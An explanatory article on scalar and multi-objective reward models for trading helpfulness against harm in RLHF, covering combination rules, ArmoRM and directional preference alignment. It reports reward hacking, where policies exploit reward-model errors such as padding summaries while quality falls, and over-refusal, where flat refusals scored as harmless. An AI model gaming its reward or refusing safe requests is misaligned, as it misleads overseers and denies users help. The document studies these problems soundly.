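# Scalar and multi-objective reward models for trading off helpfulness and harm in language model outputs

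## How a reward model scores an answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a score that predicts how people would judge the answer. To train a chat assistant, AI developers have people compare answers, train the reward model to predict their choices, and then train the assistant towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the assistant's language model is called the policy.

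Most reward models are scalar, meaning they return one number per answer. But people want at least two things from an assistant: that it serve the person asking (helpfulness) and that it avoid doing harm (harmlessness). Sometimes an answer can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. A scalar reward model combines both goals into its single number. A multi-objective reward model returns a separate score for each goal, so someone has to decide how to use the scores together to choose an answer.

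### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked kitchen sink, and the language model writes two answers. The full answer explains how to use a plunger, how to clean the trap under the sink and, if neither works, how to use a caustic drain cleaner with gloves on and the window open. The partial answer stops after the plunger and suggests a plumber. A rater picks the full answer, without having to give either one a number. The two answers and the rater's choice, called the label, make a preference pair, and the reward model learns from many thousands of these pairs. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

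To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and change its last layer, which normally gives a value to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers removed this layer and trained the network to output one number instead. The design goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the new output layer started as a random linear function. The network reads the prompt and the answer together, and the number it produces at the answer's last token is the score. The network keeps the original model's grasp of language but learns how to score answers only from the comparisons.

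What ties the number to the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the full answer 3.0 and the partial answer 1.0. The gap is 2, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the full answer is about 0.88. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. It is about 0.13 if the rater picks the full answer and about 2.13 if the rater picks the partial answer, which had a probability of about 0.12. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for either choice. The gradient of the loss with respect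 to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the rater's choice, so in this example training pushes the scores about seven times as hard when the rater picks the partial answer.

The loss never reaches zero, and should not, because raters disagree. If 88 in 100 raters would pick the full answer, the best score gap is 2, and a wider one would be overconfident. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested their models' predictions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, the predicted probabilities were very close to the rates at which raters chose each answer. They also converted the scores into Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. One unit of score is about 174 points, so a gap of 2 is roughly the gap between a strong club player and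 a master.

Disagreement among raters limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate cross-validation test, its reward models came close to that limit, predicting 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and just under 70% of the choices of other labelers. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers was lower, at about 63%.

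### The zero point and the unit

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the scores of both sink answers leaves the probability, the loss and the ranking unchanged. Since both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". Developers set an overall zero by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), its earlier work on summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 3.0 on the sink question and 1.0 on a tax question therefore does not establish that the sink answer is better.

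Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require this, and they could compare answers across prompts. The offset for each prompt is also arbitrary only in the sense that the loss doesn't constrain it, so it need not be random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled human-rated answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score on separate reference answers to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change the ranking of answers within a prompt, yet the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six open reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest falls came in models trained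 only on preference pairs. The offsets evidently carried some information about quality, presumably because one network scores every prompt, so the features it learns to reward on one prompt also raise scores on others.

Scores from two separately trained reward models are harder to compare because they lack a common unit as well as a common zero. A gap of 2 between two answers' helpfulness scores means that about 88% of raters would call the higher-scoring answer more helpful, and the same gap in harmlessness scores means that about 88% would call the higher-scoring answer less harmful. These gaps measure how much raters agree, not how much help or harm is at stake, so a trivial rudeness that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a dangerous error that half the raters miss. Training therefore provides no basis for treating a point of helpfulness as equivalent to a point of harmlessness.

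Researchers have to rescale scores from different reward models before comparing or combining them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to the range from 0 to 1. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead measures each score relative to the median score of the starting model's own answers before adding helpfulness and harmlessness together. Both conventions are reasonable, but the choice of convention can change which answer scores highest.

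### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to the sink question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 candidates when they gathered data this way. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, uses "rejection sampling" only for that version, though other writers use it interchangeably with "best-of-n".

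Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer to the sink question and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. Over many thousands of prompts the policy drifts towards whatever scores well. No human labels enter at this stage. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes:

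$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If the full sink answer is now 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer's score drops by 0.3. The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out in this rescaling too.

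According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. How much it achieves is less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a second, "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement. At a given distance from the policy's starting point, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably raise the gold-standard score. Bai and colleagues set their penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

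Errors in a reward model create a risk of reward hacking, where a policy gains score from those errors without getting better by the standard the model represents. In the summarisation work, when labelers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. A policy trained on that score can raise it by padding its summaries. The researchers also trained a series of policies harder and harder against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising, until the score was negatively correlated with people's preferences.

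*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stresses that a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, so more data and cleaner labels do not remove the problem by themselves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, across all possible randomised policies, an imperfect stand-in is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make it useless for training. Any other imperfect stand-in therefore allows some policy change that raises its expected value while lowering the expected true reward, though a given training run may not find that change.

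### Two goals, two sets of comparisons

In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. For the helpfulness comparisons, they asked an assistant for advice or help with a task, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training then treats the other reply as the better one. Bai and colleagues largely let the crowdworkers use their intuition about what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Two later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

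As instructed, the crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful reply, so those conversations got worse, and the data contained few thoughtful replies to bad requests after the first turn. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which the team partly fixed by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflicted, and reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other.

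Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even when the user means no harm. The example below adds two replies to the sink question, a refusal and a careless answer that recommends the caustic cleaner without mentioning gloves. Its scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Partial answer | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Refusal | −2.0 | 2.0 |
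| Careless answer | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The careless answer can be ruled out because the full answer scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of options where doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. Most people would think the refusal absurd here. It is an over-refusal, meaning that the assistant declined a request it could have answered safely. But it has the highest harmlessness score, so ruling it out requires a further judgement about how much harmlessness is worth.

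### Three separate choices

A developer can build in that judgement at three places, starting with the question it asks raters. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers for one overall ranking. When goals conflicted in the training data, it prioritized helpfulness, but for the final evaluations it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An "overall" preference therefore already contains a trade-off, shaped partly by whoever wrote the instructions. Anthropic asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so its raters never had to trade one for the other.

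Helpfulness and harm can be combined in one score or scored separately. Bai and colleagues pooled their two sets of comparisons to train a mixed reward model with a single output. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each model's training data also included some comparisons collected for the other. Helpfulness comparisons made up about one tenth of the safety model's training mixture.

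A combination rule turns several scores into one decision. One such rule is a weighted sum, helpfulness plus *w* times harmlessness. Applied to the table, it selects the full answer when *w* is 1, the partial answer when *w* is 3, and the refusal when *w* is 20. Another rule sets a limit, selecting the most helpful reply whose harmlessness is at least 1.5, which is the partial answer. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The weighted sums still select the same replies, but the full answer now meets the limit and replaces the partial answer. A rule with a limit therefore needs a zero point that the comparisons cannot provide. A mixed reward model has no explicit rule to inspect, and the proportions of its training data partly determine how it trades off helpfulness and harmlessness.

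A developer can choose independently what to ask raters, how many scores to train and how to combine them. For example, a developer could ask raters two questions and train one score, as Anthropic did, or ask for one overall verdict and train a separate safety score on other data. If a model with two scores and two sets of labels outperforms a scalar model trained on overall verdicts, the improvement might come from the extra score, the extra labels or the rule for combining the scores.

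## Ways to represent and combine helpfulness and harm

A mixed reward model returns one score, while separate models, such as the two Meta trained for Llama 2, return one score each. A single network can also produce several scores, and some networks then combine these into one number, so they compute more scores than they return.

### Two networks or one

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with two separate scoring models. Both started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model returns a reward that rises with helpfulness, and the other returns a cost that rises with harm. The negative of this cost serves as the harmlessness score. A developer can retrain or replace either model without changing the other, but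 has to run both on every answer.

One network with several outputs is cheaper to run, and it usually learns from ratings instead of comparisons. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA collected such ratings for *HelpSteer* (2023), where people scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, repeated the exercise with more care. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4, and the team kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. In the reward model, a linear layer turns the network's representation of the end of the answer into five numbers, one per attribute. Training is ordinary regression. It minimises the squared gap between each predicted score $\hat r_k$ and the raters' score $r_k$:

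$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat r_k - r_k)^2$$

The rating guide sets the zero and the unit of these scores, so a 3 for helpfulness is supposed to mean the same on a sink question as on a tax question. Ratings also preserve the size of a difference, whereas a preference label is the same for a pair rated 1 and 5 as for a pair rated 2 and 3. But ratings lose finer distinctions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had raters compare the same answers directly. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters consistently preferred one answer.

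The five outputs are not fully independent. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so those two outputs carry almost the same information, while verbosity was nearly uncorrelated with helpfulness (0.06). Raters also agreed much less about some attributes than others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. These figures overstate how well the raters agreed, because the team had already discarded about half of all annotations, many of them for disagreeing with the rest.

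None of the five attributes measures harm, and the raters flagged unsafe content but did not score it. Yet a model that NVIDIA trained on the helpfulness ratings alone correctly ranked 94.6% of the safety pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each pair compares a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies. Perhaps the raters counted sensible refusals as helpful, or perhaps the model, which started as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had already learned to recognize harm in its earlier training. In either case, its helpfulness score also reflects harm.

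The extra outputs didn't improve the overall RewardBench score in that comparison. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0, and the model with all five attributes scored 92.4. The best result, 94.1, came from training the helpfulness-only model further on preference pairs, with more weight on strong preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which contains more than 40,000 preference samples. The team used it for scalar reward models and generative ones, which write out a judgement in words. *RLBFF* (2025) trains on yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer meets a stated principle, so the goals no longer have to be fixed in the output layer. Other researchers train a single preference score and several attribute scores together on one backbone. The five attributes also appear in instructions to language-model judges. The prompt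 in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) lists all five, with a warning that complexity and verbosity are descriptions, not things to maximise.

### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of multiple outputs with ArmoRM, a reward model that computes 19 scores for an answer and combines them into one.

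The team started from an existing scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters and froze its weights. They added a linear layer that converts the frozen network's representation of the answer into the 19 scores. The training ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, so the team rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. Only one of the 19 scores measures safety. It comes from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels answers as safe or unsafe, and the team converted these labels to 1 and 0. They kept similar scores from different datasets separate, because 200 people had rated helpfulness for HelpSteer while GPT-4 had rated it for UltraFeedback. Most answers had ratings for only a few of the 19 scores, and the team left the missing ones out of the loss.

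Most of the scores tended to rise with verbosity. A weighted average with no negative weights would inherit that bias, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score $r_{\text{verb}}$ from each score:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verb}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback answers.

Next comes the gating layer, a small network that takes the representation of the prompt, without the answer, and produces 19 non-negative weights $g_k$ that sum to 1. The final score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

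$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

For example, suppose an answer has only two scores, 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. On an algebra question, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.95 and safety at 0.05, giving a combined score of about 0.78. On a question about picking locks, it might weight helpfulness at 0.3 and safety at 0.7, and an answer with the same scores would get 0.45.

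The team set these weights by training the gate on preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen. The trade-off between helpfulness and harm therefore comes from choices that people and other models made between whole answers, as it does in a mixed reward model. But here a developer can look at the 19 scores and the weights for any prompt to see why an answer scored well.

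ArmoRM is thus multi-objective inside and scalar at its output. For any single prompt, the gate's weights are constants and a weighted sum of linear outputs is itself one linear output, so ArmoRM scores answers exactly as some scalar reward model with the same backbone would. It differs from an ordinary scalar model because this linear output changes from prompt to prompt. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, does not summarise the gate as one fixed direction. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes ArmoRM as a set of specialised experts with a network that routes each input to the relevant ones. That overstates the separation, since the "experts" are rows of one linear layer and ArmoRM computes all 19 scores for every answer.

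On a version of RewardBench with an extra category, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for an NVIDIA model more than 40 times its size. The gain over the scalar model is large, but it cannot be attributed to the gate alone because ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and used more scores. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, still cites ArmoRM as an example of an interpretable design and describes generative reward models, which can produce written reasons for their judgments, as the newer approach.

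### A preference as a direction

ArmoRM applies the same trade-off to every user who sends the same prompt. In *Directional Preference Alignment* (DPA), which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, the user sets the trade-off. If an answer's scores are the coordinates of a point, a preference is an arrow that shows which way is better. DPA writes the arrow as a vector $v$ of length 1 and computes

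$$R(x,v,y) = v_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + v_k r_k(x,y)$$

One experiment used two scores, helpfulness and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The direction (1, 0) counts only helpfulness. Under (0.8, −0.6), each extra point of verbosity cancels three quarters of a point of helpfulness. Suppose a long answer has 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one has 60 and 40. The long answer scores higher under (1, 0), but under (0.8, −0.6) it scores 20 and the shorter one scores 24.

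The team used rejection sampling to train a policy that responds to these numbers. For each prompt, they drew five random directions, kept the best of 16 answers for each direction, and fine-tuned the policy on those answers with the direction written in the system prompt. After four rounds, a user could change the trade-off by typing different numbers, without any retraining. In SteerLM, an earlier method, the user instead asks for particular scores, such as helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. There may be no answer with those scores, whereas some available answer always lies furthest along a given direction.

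On held-out prompts, DPA reached better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or a policy trained directly on preference pairs. However, the same reward model was used to select the training answers and score the results. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with the policy trained on pairs.

The experiment did not include harm. Adding it would require the developer to restrict the directions users can choose, because a user who can choose any direction can give harmlessness no weight or a negative weight. The researchers imposed a similar restriction when they left out every direction that rewards verbosity. They also warn that a reward model could lead the policy to produce harmful content if it fails to recognise that content as harmful. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks at how many policies a developer needs to serve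 varied users. It allows only non-negative weights that sum to 1 and seeks a small portfolio of policies to cover them.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose three answers have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.8) and C (0.1, 1.0). No answer is better than another on both, so all three are on the Pareto front. With equal weights, a weighted sum gives B 0.70 and A and C 0.55 each.

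If the helpfulness scores run from 0 to 100 instead, they become 90, 60 and 10. The weighted sum then picks A, even with a weight of only 0.2 on helpfulness, because a harmlessness score between 0 and 1 can hardly affect the total. A rule that ranks answers by the lower of their two scores has the opposite problem. It picks C, because harmlessness is now the lower score for every answer. Multiplying the two scores still picks B, because every product becomes 100 times as large. But products depend on where zero lies. On the original scale, adding 2 to every harmlessness score switches the choice from B to A. Multiplication also fails with negative scores, because two bad scores multiply to a good one.

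The same problem arises in training. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with another on a different scale, and the second dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten while the first had almost no influence. Neither reward concerned harm, but rewards for helpfulness and harm add up in the same way. The paper fixed the problem by subtracting each reward's mean across all the answers to one prompt and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together.

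Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that the order of normalising and adding rewards matters. The paper criticises the common practice of adding several rewards before normalising the total in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns a single reward and the other earns none, the normalised totals are 0.71 and −0.71. The totals are the same if the better answer earns both rewards, so earning two counts for no more than earning one. Normalising each reward before adding gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the better answer earns both.

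However, normalising within a prompt can give a negligible difference in harm as much influence as a serious one. Three answers to an innocent question might have harmlessness scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. After normalisation these become −1, 0 and 1, about as far apart as the harmlessness scores of A, B and C (−1.12, 0.32 and 0.80). Normalisation also removes the absolute level of harm, so a limit on harm has to use the unnormalised scores.

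### The rules applied

The table below applies each rule to the same three answers. Helpfulness $h$ and harmlessness $s$ are again scores between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.8 | $wh+(1-w)s$ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.28 | A |
| Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.5 | $wh+(1-w)s$ | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.2 | $wh+(1-w)s$ | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.82 | C |
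| Product | $h \times s$ | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.10 | B |
| Minimum | $\min(h,s)$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | B |
| Limit of 0.7 | highest $h$ with $s \ge 0.7$ | out | 0.6 | 0.1 | B |
| Limit of 0.9 | highest $h$ with $s \ge 0.9$ | out | out | 0.1 | C |
| Switch at 0.7 | $s$ if $s < 0.7$, otherwise $h$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | B |
| Switch at 0.9 | $s$ if $s < 0.9$, otherwise $h$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | B |

A weighted sum trades helpfulness against harmlessness at a constant rate. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of four points of harmlessness, however harmful the answer already is. As the helpfulness weight rises, the choice changes from C to B at 2/7 and from B to A at 2/3. For some sets of answers, though, no weight selects the compromise. If B had scores of 0.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum would pick A or C at every weight, while the product and the minimum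 would still pick B. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses language models to design molecules, avoids weighted sums for this reason, arguing that a sum lets the model maximise one easy property by sacrificing another.

The weight also affects how the policy changes during training. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) prove that a small training step raises a score if that score covaries positively with the combined reward across the policy's current answers. If A, B and C start out equally likely, helpfulness rises at first only when the helpfulness weight is above 0.48, and harmlessness only when it is below 0.53. At a weight of 0.6, the policy would eventually settle on B, which is less harmful than the starting average, but its first steps make it more harmful. A strong KL penalty could keep the policy at that more harmful stage. In Lu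 and Jiang's own experiments, which measured accuracy, brevity and clarity, scores that were easy to raise often improved while accuracy fell. This happened with most of the nine combination methods they tested on one small model, but only with the plain weighted sum on another.

Multiplying the two scores makes each count in proportion to the other, so a harmless but useless answer gets a low reward, as does a helpful but dangerous one. OpenAI has used a reward of this form. The product can still allow a trade-off. Paunova gives a version that raises each score to a power, and with powers of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, A wins. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* achieves a similar effect with Bradley–Terry scores by applying a log-sigmoid transformation before adding them.

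The minimum depends only on the worse score. Raising B's harmlessness from 0.8 to 1.0 would leave its result at 0.6, so the minimum would not reward a policy for that improvement. Smoothed versions of the minimum, which *C-MORAL* also considers, reward it slightly.

Under a limit on harm, an answer below the harmlessness threshold is unacceptable however helpful it is, and extra harmlessness above the threshold is worth nothing. It matters whether the limit applies to each answer or to the average. Li and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, a training method with separate reward and cost models, as limiting the cost of every answer, while Paunova describes it as limiting the average cost. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.7, the best policy in the example gives A one time in six and B otherwise. Its average harmlessness is exactly 0.7 and its average helpfulness is 0.65, higher than B's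 0.6, but one answer in six is well below the threshold. Training usually enforces an average limit by maximising $h + \lambda s$ and raising $\lambda$ whenever the policy is too harmful. Here $\lambda$ would have to reach 0.5, where A and B tie. An average limit is therefore a weighted sum in which the developer chooses the acceptable level of harm and training finds the weight.

Developers could also rank answers by harmlessness and use helpfulness only to break ties, which Paunova calls a lexicographic rule. This rule picks C. Two decimal scores are almost never equal, so helpfulness would rarely matter unless the harmlessness score had only a few levels.

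A switch returns either the helpfulness score or the harmlessness score, and Meta used a rule of this kind for Llama 2. In the table, a simple switch with a harmlessness threshold of 0.9 gives B, which fails, its harmlessness score of 0.8 and gives C, which passes, its helpfulness score of 0.1. B ranks above C despite failing because the rule compares a harmlessness score with a helpfulness score. Other switches depend on the prompt. They use only harmlessness for risky prompts, which picks C, and only helpfulness for the rest, which picks A. Switching by prompt is an extreme form of ArmoRM's gate that puts all the weight on one score.

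Liu and colleagues recommend a rule that avoids the problem with the threshold. Under this rule, one reward counts only if a more important one reaches a set level. If the rule were applied to harm, every answer would receive its harmlessness score, but only answers whose harmlessness passed the threshold would also receive their helpfulness score. As long as helpfulness is never negative, every answer that passes scores higher than every answer that fails. With a threshold of 0.9, the totals are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.1 for C. In their tests on reasoning tasks, this rule worked better than giving the more important reward a larger weight, because the policy often kept optimizing the easier reward whatever the weights were.

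Other methods replace fixed weights with weights that change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs than fixed weights across several models and datasets. The gains were limited for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy. Li and colleagues rescale the gradients of the two goals so that neither dominates just because it is larger, then combine these gradients instead of the scores.

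## Theory of what a single score can and cannot express

A single score can rank answers according to any trade-off that a developer can write down as a fixed formula for scoring an answer. Critics of scalar reward models often object that one number cannot represent a trade-off, and Lambert makes a version of this objection when he describes the preferences behind RLHF as multidimensional and "squashed into one number". The objection is wrong about ranking answers under such a formula, but a single number does not record how much each goal contributed to it.

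### Any fixed formula gives a single score

Take a reward model with separate scores for helpfulness, $h(x,y)$, and harmlessness, $s(x,y)$, and any formula $f$ that turns the two into one number. Then define

$$r(x,y) = f\big(h(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)$$

This $r$ is an ordinary scalar reward. It ranks every set of answers exactly as the two scores and the formula do, and a policy trained on it receives the same rewards. This holds whether the formula is a weighted sum, a product or a minimum. It also holds for a limit on the harm in each answer. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, for example, $r$ can equal the helpfulness score for answers that meet the limit and −1 for those that don't.

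The trade-off between helpfulness and harm can change from prompt to prompt, because the scalar reward $r$ depends on the prompt as well as the answer. ArmoRM varies the trade-off with an explicit gate, but a scalar model trained on preference pairs can learn to do the same without one.

A reader commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, observed that if an agent computes a vector of values V and then applies a fixed function S, it is doing normal single-objective learning with the objective S(V). The reader still saw advantages in keeping the values separate, because a person can inspect V and can change S while the system is running.

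In the last section's example, answer A (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.2 for harmlessness) and answer C (0.1 and 1.0) each scored 0.55 under equal weights. A developer who sees only the reward model's total cannot tell the useful but risky answer from the safe but nearly useless one, or calculate how different weights would change the totals. The separate scores make both possible. Best-of-n can use new weights immediately, but a policy already trained on the old total needs more training unless it learned to take the weights as an input, as in Directional Preference Alignment.

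Separate scores may also make learning easier. Two reward models that can represent the same function can still differ in how well they learn it from a limited number of labels. Separate labels indicate which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, whereas a scalar model has to infer the influence of each goal from labels that record only which answer is better overall. Only experiments can establish how much this helps.

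### What pooled labels lose

Suppose a developer pools two sets of labels comparing the full sink answer with the partial one. Half the labels come from raters judging helpfulness, who all pick the full answer. The other half come from raters judging harmlessness, who all pick the partial answer. With $d$ for the full answer's score minus the partial answer's, and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the Bradley–Terry probability, the average loss is

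$$L(d) = -\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only when $d = 0$. Training therefore gives the two answers equal scores, so the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning.

Now suppose the two answers differ only by a comma, and the raters choose at random. The labels again split evenly, the loss is the same, and the scores come out equal. A model with two outputs would separate the cases, showing large gaps in opposite directions on the two goals for the full and partial answers, and almost no gap on either goal for the answers that differ by a comma. This distinction is useful to a developer because it is worth looking for a third answer that would satisfy both groups only when the goals conflict.

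If helpfulness raters supplied three quarters of the labels, the fitted gap would be ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the full answer. The number of labels for each goal thus acts as a weight. But the two kinds of label offset each other only when they fall on prompts that look alike to the model. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in different kinds of conversation, so a mixed reward model could often infer from the prompt which goal the rater was judging.

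Pooling can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose one answer is slightly clearer but contains a dangerous mistake, and scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness, while a plainer answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If 60% of the labels concern helpfulness and every rater picks the answer that scores higher on the goal being judged, the dangerous answer wins 60% of the labels and gets the higher reward. A weighted sum with the same 60:40 proportions would give it 0.42 and the plainer answer 0.76. The labels record only which answer won, not by how much. They reflect some of the margin if raters are unsure about close calls. If the helpfulness raters split 52 to 48 in favour of the dangerous answer, it would win only about 31% of all labels.

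*Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's goal. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines labels across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for the alternatives it beats, regardless of the margin. It proposes estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that an average hides.

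### The compromise that no weight selects

A weighted sum can fail to select a compromise answer, whatever the weights. For example, three answers might have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: X (1, 0), Y (0.4, 0.4) and Z (0, 1). X is maximally helpful but fully harmful, Y is modestly helpful with modest risk, and Z is a useless refusal. All three are on the Pareto front.

Suppose output X scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, Z scores 0 and 1, and Y scores 0.4 on both. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, X totals $w$, Z totals $1-w$ and Y totals 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so Y never wins. Y lies below the straight line from X to Z, and a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the set's convex hull. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite this as a limitation of scalar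 rewards, noting that no linear weighting favours solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front.

Multiplying the two scores ranks Y first, with 0.16 against 0 for X and Z. The product is also a single score, so a scalar reward model could learn it. The example is therefore evidence against linear weights but not against nonlinear scalar rewards.

### Goals for the average and goals for each answer

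A policy can give different answers to the same prompt. The table below compares three policies that always give one answer with a fourth that gives X half the time and Z half the time.

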